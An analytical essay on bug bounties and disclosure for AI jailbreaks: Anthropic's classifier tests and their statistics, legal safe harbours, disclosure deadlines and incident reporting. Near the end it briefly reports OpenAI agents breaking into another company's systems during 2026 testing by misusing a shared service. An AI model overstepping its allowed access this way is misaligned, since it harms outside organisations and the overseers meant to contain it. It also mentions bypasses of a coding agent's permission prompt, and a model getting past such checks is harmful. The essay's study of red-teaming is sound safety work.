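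Someone then has to decide whether an answer is detailed enough to be dangerous. In Anthropic's published tests, a model without safeguards answered the same questions, and software listed the key points in its answers. An answer obtained by a tester counted as a success if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. For its current programme, Anthropic uses an internal scoring guide and decides rewards at its "sole criteria and discretion". *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) objects that companies have a reason to understate the severity of what testers find, because they like to boast that their models withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release.

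In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain why Anthropic looks for universal jailbreaks. They are mainly worried about people without scientific training, who would need help with many steps of a complex process and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Suppose such a person needs a full answer at each of ten steps and has a 60% chance of getting one each time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

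Willison (2025) was disappointed by this goal, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. His objection is strongest for attackers who already know most of the process and need help with only one or two steps. A jailbreak that works on one question is also more likely to work on a similar one, so the steps may not be independent.

### From a trial round to standing programmes

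Anthropic announced its first universal-jailbreak round in August 2024, in Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. At that time no technology company had a formal process for paying outside researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). The main rounds since then are:

| Opened | Company | What testers attacked | Top prize |
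|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Filters it had not yet released | $15,000 |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Public demonstration on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $20,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Unreleased filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Claude Opus 4 | $25,000 |
| By March 2026 | Anthropic | The filters on its newest model | $35,000 |
| 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5, only in the Codex desktop application | $25,000 |
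| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 and later frontier models | $50,000 |

The early rounds were short tests of safeguards not yet in public use. The round described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) closed on 18 May, and four days later the company moved its testers to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic now accepts reports from approved testers at any time. This is a clear improvement, because people keep inventing jailbreaks after a round closes, and a new model may be vulnerable to jailbreaks that the old one resisted.

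OpenAI started later than Anthropic. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and listed only Anthropic as having a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that two British government agencies welcomed new programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic later that year.

OpenAI planned to run its GPT-5.5 contest for about three months. It made the programme permanent on 9 July 2026 and also applied the doubled prize to GPT-5.5 until testing of that model ended on 27 July. The announcement included no contest results, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI raised the prize because testers had found too little or because it considered the risk more serious.

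The bounties also cover fewer subjects than they did. Anthropic's 2024 announcement covered cybersecurity as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its current paid programme covers only biological threats. It has opened a separate, unpaid channel for cyberattacks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can use it to report jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement.

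### The tests of 2024 and 2025

Only Anthropic has published detailed results from such a programme. The programme tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that it trains on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The models and filters in the first tests are now several generations old, so those results don't describe Anthropic's current products.

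Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype system protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Participants tried over two months to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the system's design to them and, for most of the programme, told them which answers had passed and let them resubmit once.

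The testers filed 113 reports. When an answer needed only half the detail of the unguarded model's, no report contained answers to all ten questions, but nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five, and the most successful tester got answers to six across all their reports. In many of the highest-scoring reports, testers had exploited weaknesses in the scoring rather than in the filters, so the answers were probably less useful to an attacker than the scores suggest.

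One report did appear to answer every question. The filter had flagged the harmful content, but the surrounding software kept sending text for a short time afterwards. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to a fault in the installation and did not count it as a universal jailbreak. The distinction helps engineers decide what to repair, but an attacker would still have had the answers.

Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys about how long people had worked. From those surveys and its usage logs, it estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is therefore cautious. Anthropic paid an average of roughly $20 per hour of testing, but it based rewards on how many questions a jailbreak answered rather than on time worked.

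The prototype was also nearly unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, and most of those requests were presumably harmless. No one could have jailbroken a filter that refused everything, so a failure to break a safeguard means little without the rate of wrongful refusals.

Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version, with rules covering chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes as statistically insignificant. Running the model with it took 23.7% more computing. In automated tests it stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the 183 people in the bounty had not attacked this version. They had failed to break an earlier one, so the paper's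 two main results, resistance to human testers and a refusal rate low enough for ordinary use, come from different systems.

A public demonstration, apparently of the improved filters, ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anyone could try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did over the next two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The other two entrants used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

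Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the total may leave out people who tried but never passed a question. On the third day, the company announced two prizes, $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid the four successful entrants $55,000 in total.

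Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier to defeat than a real product would be. Entrants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. With a real product, it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered the filters and fix the weaknesses they found. Both points are fair, but a real attacker can also take longer than a week.

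### What later rounds found

Testers did find universal jailbreaks in later versions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report tests of four more systems, each with eight questions. The table puts them beside the earlier results:

| Filters tested | Testing effort | Universal jailbreaks | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024 | About 4,720 hours | None | About 44% |
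| Public demonstration, 2025 | About 3,700 hours | 1 | Not given separately |
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 queries | 4 | 0.1% |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 queries | 1 | 0.1% |
| A cheap filter backed by a more accurate one | 569,000 queries | None in the bounty; some found by experts outside it | 0.1% |
| Production system, January 2026 | Over 1,700 hours | None | 0.05% |

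The refusal rates measure different things. The 44% and 0.05% figures are shares of Anthropic's own traffic, while the 0.1% figures are settings the company chose using a public collection of chatbot conversations. Even so, refusals have clearly fallen, from nearly half of all requests to about one in 2,000.

The improvement in resistance is less certain and could easily be due to chance. Cunningham and colleagues count "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning jailbreaks that answered at least six of the eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers found 13 in the system with separate filters and two in the system with one combined filter, less than half as many per query. But if the combined filter had been no stronger than the separate ones, 226,000 queries would have produced about four such jailbreaks on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

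The number of universal jailbreaks also depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak in a footnote as one that works on a majority of the questions, but in their results they use the term for jailbreaks that work on all eight. Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the system that combined a filter that uses little compute with a better one. Each worked on at least six of the eight questions, so all five could count as universal under the footnote's definition.

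Results for the same system depended heavily on who tested it, and the bounty alone would have made it look more secure than it was. Nobody in the bounty found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. According to another footnote, expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

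Tests by outsiders in 2026 had similar results. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found many universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It treats the failure to find any in those last two models as setting a minimum cost for breaking them, with no upper limit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, also writing in August 2026, report that somebody had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

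The time experts need to break a model is therefore more informative than whether a particular group managed it. At Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, the time testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly. Safeguards have improved considerably by that measure, but AISI still got past them in every system it tested, as UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) notes.

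### What 183 failures show

When every tester fails, we can calculate the most that the result lets us conclude. Suppose that n testers work independently and each has the same chance p of finding a universal jailbreak. Each tester fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n.

If p is large, it would be very surprising for everyone to fail. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of n failures has dropped to 5%:

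(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly p = 3/n. With 183 testers, it is 3/183, or about 1.6%. If each tester's chance of success had been higher than that, the chance of all 183 failing would have been less than 5%.

If each tester had a 1.6% chance of success, about 16 of 1,000 similar testers would succeed, and if even one of them posted the method online, others could use it. The test can't distinguish a true chance of 1.6% from one that is far lower, or even zero.

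The public demonstration gives a more realistic figure. One universal jailbreak among 339 participants is a success rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, there is a 58% chance that none of 183 testers would find one. So the first test could easily have ended without a success even if the prototype had been no stronger than the filters in the demonstration.

The bound applies only to people like the 183, working under the same conditions. They had applied, passed Anthropic's selection and accepted its terms. Much more skilled specialists at a government laboratory, for example, could have a 50% chance of success without contradicting the result, because the calculation contains no information about them.

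The time each tester spends matters in the same way. The active testers averaged about 26 hours each. In the later test of the combined filter, the one universal jailbreak took one person 100 hours to find. If a safeguard always takes one person 100 hours to break, 183 people who each stop after 26 hours will all fail, and the next person who works for 100 hours will succeed. Adding a thousand more 26-hour testers would make the bound look much better but wouldn't reveal the weakness.

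A $15,000 prize may not justify months of an expert's work, but a criminal group that expects to gain more could pay for those months and for the automated tools that helped experts defeat one of the later systems. Testers also had little reason to develop a more powerful attack, Sharma and colleagues point out, because the bounty paid for answers once they were half as detailed as the unguarded model's.

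The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because many testers had probably read about the same jailbreaks and tried similar things. If the 183 people's efforts were equivalent to only 30 independent attempts, the upper bound would be about 10%.

We can make a similar calculation with hours instead of people if we assume that every hour is equally likely to produce a success. No successes in 4,720 hours would then give 95% confidence that the rate is below about one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. For the production system of January 2026, which had no successes in about 1,700 hours, the limit is about one per 570 hours. Five people working 40-hour weeks would put in that many hours in under three weeks. The newer result is statistically weaker, but it concerns a product that people can use.

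In other ways, the bounty could well overstate the chance that a real attacker with the same skill and time would succeed. The testers knew how the system worked and received feedback on their answers. They also didn't have to hide, because Anthropic had invited them to attack, whereas an ordinary user who keeps triggering the filters may lose their account.

### Whether to run such a bounty

Patrick Levermore examined the case for and against these bounties in *AI safety bounties*, a report he wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in the first half of 2023, before the current programmes existed. He thought the bounties were worth trying, at $50,000 to $500,000 per programme, but expected them to work less well than conventional bug bounties because flaws in AI systems are harder to fix quickly.

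The nearest precedent is OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which received 1,500 entries about problematic answers and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in OpenAI credits. One researcher thought OpenAI's staff had learned nothing valuable from the entries, mainly because the company had made mistakes in setting up the contest. The researcher suggested asking entrants for several examples of one underlying problem. Current programmes do something similar when they require one jailbreak to work on every question.

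Levermore expected most individual reports to be of little use, but a company could learn from a large number of them which kinds of attack are easiest and therefore need attention first. He also hoped bounties would help people with a talent for this work get noticed and hired. Outsiders may be more willing than a company's own staff to find fault with its product, though this advantage shrinks if the company alone decides which findings count.

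Levermore also took the risks seriously. A bounty that requires secrecy could suppress public warnings, because people who would have posted a jailbreak online submit it privately instead. Testers might also produce dangerous instructions, or learn skills that they later misuse. Alex Rice, then HackerOne's chief technology officer, told Levermore that well-resourced criminals would probably find the same flaws anyway, and that a bounty makes well-meaning people more likely to find them first. HackerOne makes its money from bounties, but the argument is reasonable for flaws that are easy to find. It is weaker for flaws that people would look for only if the prize were large. Levermore was unsure whether bounties would remain beneficial as models became more capable, and recommended reviewing their safety every year.

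Of his three proposed designs, he preferred one in which an independent body or a government would define dangerous behaviour and let the public try to produce it, for prizes of up to $1 million. What OpenAI and Anthropic have built is closest to his third choice, in which a company invites trusted people to test a private system. Their caution is understandable when the questions concern biological weapons. But an independent body could choose the questions and grade the answers while still admitting only approved testers, which would address much of the objection to companies evaluating their own systems.

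The British advice of 2025 is more practical. *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post by the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), covers both paid and unpaid programmes for reporting ways around a model's safeguards. The two agencies drew partly on AISI's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents, according to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*.

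The agencies advise a developer to have mature security management before inviting reports, because otherwise its staff may mishandle them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the rest of the advice, the developer should define the scope clearly enough for participants to know what counts as success, and deal with the weaknesses its own reviews find before opening the programme. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique number. The agencies warn that sorting reports can take a lot of work, and that a programme does not automatically make a model safer.

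A fixed set of questions largely satisfies the advice on scope. The advice to review first also matters when interpreting results. A bounty in which everyone fails is more impressive if the company's staff had already removed the easy jailbreaks than if nobody had checked the system. Outsiders can tell the difference only if the company says how much testing it did beforehand.

The agencies left several questions open, including how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, how to handle jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, and how to fix the weaknesses that testers report. Anthropic's later work suggests an answer to the last question. Cunningham and colleagues studied how attackers had got past the earlier filters, then redesigned the filters to judge each answer together with its question. The production system that followed refused fewer requests than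 the version in the 2025 paper, and testers found high-risk vulnerabilities in it at a lower rate than in any other system Cunningham and colleagues tested.

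## Who may test, who may publish and what becomes of a report

Anthropic and OpenAI invited testers to attack Anthropic's filters and OpenAI's biological safeguards, but most people who come across a flaw in an AI model don't have the company's permission to test it. AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and automatic monitoring may not be able to distinguish researchers from criminals. The most likely penalty is a closed account, which also ends the research. The company could also sue, and the testing might break the law even if the company doesn't object.

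### Permission to test

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and both prosecutors and companies can bring cases under it. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The policy concerns security flaws, so someone testing a chatbot for bias can't be sure it covers them.

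Researchers also face Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office's exemptions give researchers what Longpre and colleagues call "limited allowances". In October 2024 the office recommended against a new exemption for research on generative AI, largely because it attributed researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their own platforms rather than to Section 1201, and an exemption would not have restored accounts those companies had closed.

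Earlier that year, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and many co-authors had asked the companies themselves for two promises. A legal safe harbour would rule out lawsuits over good-faith research that follows a disclosure policy. A technical safe harbour would protect the same researchers from losing their accounts. Longpre and the co-authors considered companies' own research access programmes a poor substitute because the company chooses who takes part.

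One objection is that anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. The paper suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, and that suspended researchers should be able to appeal. Vouching would suit graduate students better than the independent bug hunters who submit many of the reports in conventional bounty programs.

About a third of the AI companies with a policy or contact page now offer a legal safe harbour, but the protection depends on the wording. In the May 2026 rules of its security bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its policy, but does not promise to leave the researcher's account open. Anthropic alone decides whether someone made a good-faith effort. It generally presumes good faith if researchers meet a list of conditions, including complying with all applicable laws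 at all times. This condition weakens the promise, since researchers most need protection when it is unclear whether their testing was lawful.

Anthropic also doesn't say in its bounty rules whether its safe harbour covers testing for jailbreaks. The security bounty excludes jailbreaks, but Anthropic asks people who find one to email the details. OpenAI was clearer in its earlier bounty rules, which offered no payment for most flaws in model behaviour but expressly extended the safe harbour to research on them.

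Google points researchers to an exception in its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. Under this exception, academics and security researchers can test a product and report what they find through its feedback button. The exception helps them stay within the terms of service, but it is not a promise that Google will not sue.

Bounty platforms have begun to treat AI research separately. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty has one field for a general safe harbour and another for an AI safe harbour. Both fields were empty in May 2026, which may mean that Anthropic had adopted neither safe harbour or just that nobody had filled in the fields.

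One company can't waive another's rights, so a researcher who follows a flaw from OpenAI's website into a supplier's software, as Hacktron's team did with the Discourse forum, can't rely on OpenAI's promise there.

A company cannot make it legal to possess certain kinds of evidence. If an image model produces sexual abuse material involving children, saving the image as proof may itself be a crime. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database's form gave guidance on this, although Google directs researchers to its separate channel for illegal content.

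### Permission to publish

In its bounty rules, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish what they find, but tells them not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until it gives written permission. The rules set no deadline for that permission. They allow researchers to report similar flaws to other organisations.

A researcher who sets a 90-day deadline and publishes after Anthropic fails to reply in that time has broken the policy and could lose the safe harbour. Even announcing the deadline might disqualify the disclosure, which must be "unconditional". Anthropic probably did not mean that word to cover an ordinary publication date, since it appears beside a ban on extortion and threats, but Anthropic decides how to interpret it.

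Invitation-only programmes require more secrecy. The non-disclosure agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". A tester therefore can't disclose a successful jailbreak, a failed attempt, a disagreement over grading or how long OpenAI took to respond.

The argument for secrecy is stronger for a jailbreak than for most software vulnerabilities. Once a vendor has released a patch, publication endangers only the customers who haven't installed it. A jailbreak may have no complete fix, it may work on other companies' models, and people may be able to use it just by copying text. If it gets a model to answer questions about biological weapons, the answers are dangerous too. CERT/CC waits before publishing because a warning without a remedy favours attackers, and that reason could apply indefinitely to a jailbreak with no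 complete fix.

But when reports stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether the company acted on them. Businesses may build products that rely on safeguards the company knows are broken. A company also has less reason to fix flaws quickly when it controls the publication date.

Secrecy terms bind only people who accept them, and many jailbreaks still become public. Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report, partly because developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of flaw. They say this confusion contributes to a culture of posting jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. A company that wants fewer jailbreaks published could start by making them easier to report.

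Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate the attack method from the facts about how the company handled the report. Attackers can use the wording of a jailbreak, but they gain much less from knowing that a company received a serious report on 3 March and had not fixed the flaw by June. Google and Anthropic already publish facts like these about other people's software.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, began a trial in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, it names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date its deadline expires. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, expected more public attention to unfixed bugs but argued that the notices are "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". His main aim was to help companies that build on a supplier's code, because they often don't know a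 fix is on its way. The trial was still running in November 2026, when the team listed reports it had sent to Apple on 30 October. Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind that uses AI to find vulnerabilities, publishes the same details.

Anthropic's method gives away even less. When it has reported a vulnerability in open-source software, or plans to, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Anthropic's list of these hashes had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Anthropic adds the vulnerability's severity to an entry once it has sent the report, and the project's name only when the period of secrecy ends.

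OpenAI and Anthropic could keep similar lists of the jailbreaks reported in their models. An entry could show only a hash of the report for years, along with when the report arrived, how serious the company judged it to be and whether the company had dealt with it. A company could leave embarrassing reports off its list, but anyone who had sent one and received a copy of its hash would notice. The remaining risk is that news of a working jailbreak encourages others to look for one, but this seems small because outside testers have already found jailbreaks in so many models.

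Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives partner organisations access to Mythos, a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities. At first the partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. An Anthropic spokeswoman said they had asked for this confidentiality, according to Tech Brew. In May 2026 Anthropic allowed them to share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they follow responsible disclosure norms (Quartz, 2026). These findings mostly concern other people's software, so the change is weak evidence of how open Anthropic would be about flaws in Claude.

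### Deadlines for others and for themselves

All three of the largest developers also report vulnerabilities in other people's products. They are then in the position of the researcher, and their rules show how much time they think a vendor should have:

| Company | When it reports someone else's vulnerability | When someone reports a vulnerability in its own products |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Publishes after 90 days, or sooner if the vendor releases a fix | Expects "to be held to the same standard" |
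| Anthropic | Aims to publish after 90 days or once a patch is out, whichever comes first | The researcher waits for written confirmation, with no deadline |
| OpenAI | Usually waits for the vendor's consent, with no strict timetable and several exceptions | The researcher waits for a fix or "sufficient mitigation", then agrees a timetable with OpenAI |

Google is the most consistent. It calls on all researchers to adopt disclosure deadlines of some kind and invites them to copy its policy word for word. Google can give a vendor another 14 days if the vendor has scheduled a patch for a specific day within that period. Anthropic can give the same extension if the vendor asks and is making progress.

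The deadlines are much shorter when criminals are already using the flaw. Google then supports publication after seven days if the vendor has issued neither a patch nor a public warning. It concedes that this may be too little time to update a product, but a vendor can at least tell customers how to protect themselves. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) also sets a target of seven days, with a possible extension of seven more, but only for critical vulnerabilities.

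The policies differ more on what happens after a patch. Suppose a vendor releases one on day 47. Google's general policy would allow publication immediately. Under its *90+30 policy*, Google Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install the update, then publishes on day 77. Anthropic generally withholds full technical details for 45 days after a patch, in this case until day 92. If the vendor has released nothing by day 90 and gets no extension, all three policies call for publication.

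A researcher who reported a flaw to Anthropic on the same terms would have no such date. A deadline wouldn't burden a vendor that fixes flaws promptly, so Anthropic would have a weak defence if it argued that it does so and that deadlines exist to move vendors who ignore reports. A better defence is that some faults in a model can't be fixed in 90 days. That would justify a longer period for jailbreaks, or a deadline for publishing only the existence and status of the flaw, but not an open-ended wait for ordinary vulnerabilities in Anthropic's websites and applications.

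OpenAI's policies for reporting flaws and for receiving reports both leave most of the decisions to OpenAI. When it reports a flaw to somebody else, it may publish without consent if the two sides differ materially over how severe the flaw is or how to patch it. Under its earlier rules for flaws reported to it, OpenAI settled the severity at its own discretion. Anthropic generally defers to other maintainers' judgement of severity, so under its policies the vendor decides how severe a flaw is, whether Anthropic is making the report or receiving it.

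OpenAI stays out of other companies' bounties, so it also avoids the confidentiality terms that usually come with a reward and remains free to publish.

In the first weeks of Anthropic's list, the security vendor VulnCheck counted ten findings that were past the 90-day limit and still undisclosed, with another 168 due in the following month. VulnCheck also complained that the policy seemed to contradict itself. The promise to share details after a patch or 90 days, whichever comes first, does seem hard to reconcile with the 45-day wait, although Anthropic may mean a short notice in the first case and full technical details in the second. The policy also lets Anthropic adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances. Anthropic has since published details of many more findings, including flaws in Linux, the database PostgreSQL and LibreOffice.

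### One report for several companies

A researcher whose jailbreak works on models from four companies may have to fill in four different forms. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), another paper by Longpre and many co-authors, called for standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes with a legal safe harbour, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that Longpre and colleagues built a year later, is an attempt to provide the standard reports and the shared system.

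Forms for reporting flaws vary widely in length. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs public security databases, has a form with 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory, while OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has seven, four of them compulsory. A short form brings in more reports, but the developer may have to write back for details. Of the forms compared, only those from CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, although people who receive reports said they need to know this to decide what to handle first.

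FLARE-AI limits the length of its form by first asking three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities. The first two answers determine which later questions appear. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

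The tool then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. If the report names a particular model, FLARE-AI suggests its developer and the relevant security agencies, coordinators and incident databases as recipients. The reporter can send the report to any of them in one step, or download it without sending it. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default, partly because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

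The form has so far been tested with users only in small trials. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They pointed out unclear terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option, and Longpre and colleagues changed the form accordingly. These trials can't show whether the form leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them sooner, and Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research.

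Easier distribution also has drawbacks. Each extra recipient of a working jailbreak could leak it. A tool that sends one report to a dozen companies can also send them an invalid report written by a language model, which each company then has to check. FLARE-AI would need some way to limit this, such as letting coordinators check a report before it goes to everyone.

A common reporting form also can't make companies cooperate. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models may have the same flaw. FLARE-AI avoids this problem by letting the finder tell everyone at once. That might have saved Boucher's team some work when they reported their invisible-text flaw, but it would not have made the companies fix it.

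### How companies handle reports

The time companies take to fix a reported flaw varies from hours, as with the login flaw that Hacktron reported to OpenAI, to the months that Microsoft needed for EchoLeak. Under a strict 90-day rule, the details of EchoLeak would probably have come out before the fix. EchoLeak had several causes and was probably harder to fix, so the longer time doesn't show that Microsoft cared less.

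Wiz, a cloud security company, said in 2025 that almost half of its attempts to tell leading AI companies about leaked passwords and keys failed to reach the company or got no response. Wiz sells products that find such leaks, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. But leaked keys are among the easiest problems to check and fix, so the silence suggests that nobody was reading the messages.

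A much larger record covers the reports Anthropic sends to open-source projects. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects. The projects had acknowledged 3,635 (71%) and patched 629 (12%). Both shares will probably rise, since Anthropic had sent some of the reports only days earlier. The maintainers are often volunteers, so we can't infer from these figures how a large AI developer would respond to the same reports.

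Much work remains after somebody finds a flaw. Anthropic's models had identified 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Of the reports sent to maintainers, 1,862 had gone through that review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, without that review, and says they may include false positives. More than 4,000 confirmed findings had apparently not yet reached maintainers, which Anthropic attributes mainly to limited capacity.

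In its bounty rules, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report of a flaw within three business days and to act promptly, but it names no date for a fix. If its only response is to describe the risk in its documentation, it may pay $100. It may close false or theoretical reports written by AI as "Not Applicable", a rule that is hard to avoid when there are so many such reports.

The coding agent Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs certain commands, and researchers have found ways around that step. Anthropic's rules treat these flaws differently from others. The company says it is working on a more general fix and, until that is ready, will probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. Repairing the common cause makes more sense than repairing each case, and paying once for one cause is normal. But the rules give no date for the fix, and a researcher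 whose report Anthropic closes as a duplicate may receive no money and still need the company's permission to publish.

Anthropic treats features released as a research preview or beta as "non-core" for their first month, which presumably means lower rewards. This may spare it from paying for faults that its engineers are about to find anyway. OpenAI instead pays 30% more for flaws in recent features, which gives researchers a reason to look at new code before attackers do.

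Even a report that leads to a fix may never appear in a public record. OpenAI doesn't assign CVE numbers to jailbreaks, hallucinations or ways around its policies, or to ordinary vulnerabilities that it considers unimportant. A jailbreak that OpenAI receives, pays for and blocks can therefore be missing from every public database, and the non-disclosure agreement may prevent the finder from mentioning it. Google, by contrast, will issue a CVE number on request for any valid vulnerability within its remit.

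When a tester and a company disagree about severity or payment, the company usually decides. Longpre and colleagues describe a 2024 event at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference where an independent panel settled disputes instead. Participants received a document stating what a model was meant to do, then used a dedicated platform to submit reports with statistical evidence that it did something else. A similar panel could hear appeals from a company's bounty without publishing any jailbreaks, as long as its members signed the same confidentiality agreement as the testers.

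## What developers publish about their own security, and how they disclosed incidents

Bug bounties and disclosure policies cover flaws that outsiders find. AI developers also publish information about their own security. In 2026, several had to disclose that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. The developer usually held most of the evidence, so it had considerable influence over what the public learned and when.

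### What an outsider can check

The easiest material to find is a trust page, where a company lists its security certificates for business customers. Two common ones are ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, an accounting firm's opinion on a company's security controls. Outsiders can check that a certificate exists and which products it covers, but companies normally show the full SOC 2 report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential. A certificate that covers a chatbot and its customers' data is no evidence about the security of a separate research network. OpenAI's largest incident of 2026 began in such a network.

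A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company watches for and what protections it will apply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has sections on managing security risks and on reporting incidents externally. Outsiders can compare versions of a framework to see whether the company has weakened its promises, but they usually can't tell whether it keeps them. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers on evidence up to 3 June. The index concluded that published frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority. No company scored above a B− for its framework.

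Companies publish system cards with new models to report the results of their own tests. In risk reports, they argue more broadly that the remaining dangers are acceptable. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests on a released model, but not on one that the company keeps in-house. Companies also fill in standard questionnaires, such as the one behind OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). These make companies easier to compare, but each company still writes its own answers.

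An incident report is easier to check when a victim has its own logs, because the two accounts of the dates and damage can be compared. A report by outside evaluators can be better still if they have seen the raw evidence, though its value depends on who chose the evidence and the questions.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise

After its agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI wrote that each security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls". It said it had changed the research environment where the attack began by requiring every workload to run in its own small virtual machine, initially blocking all outgoing network access, and removing a shared service the agents had misused. An auditor could check each of these steps, but the public evidence for them is OpenAI's own account, because the outside investigators it invited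 agreed not to assess its fixes.

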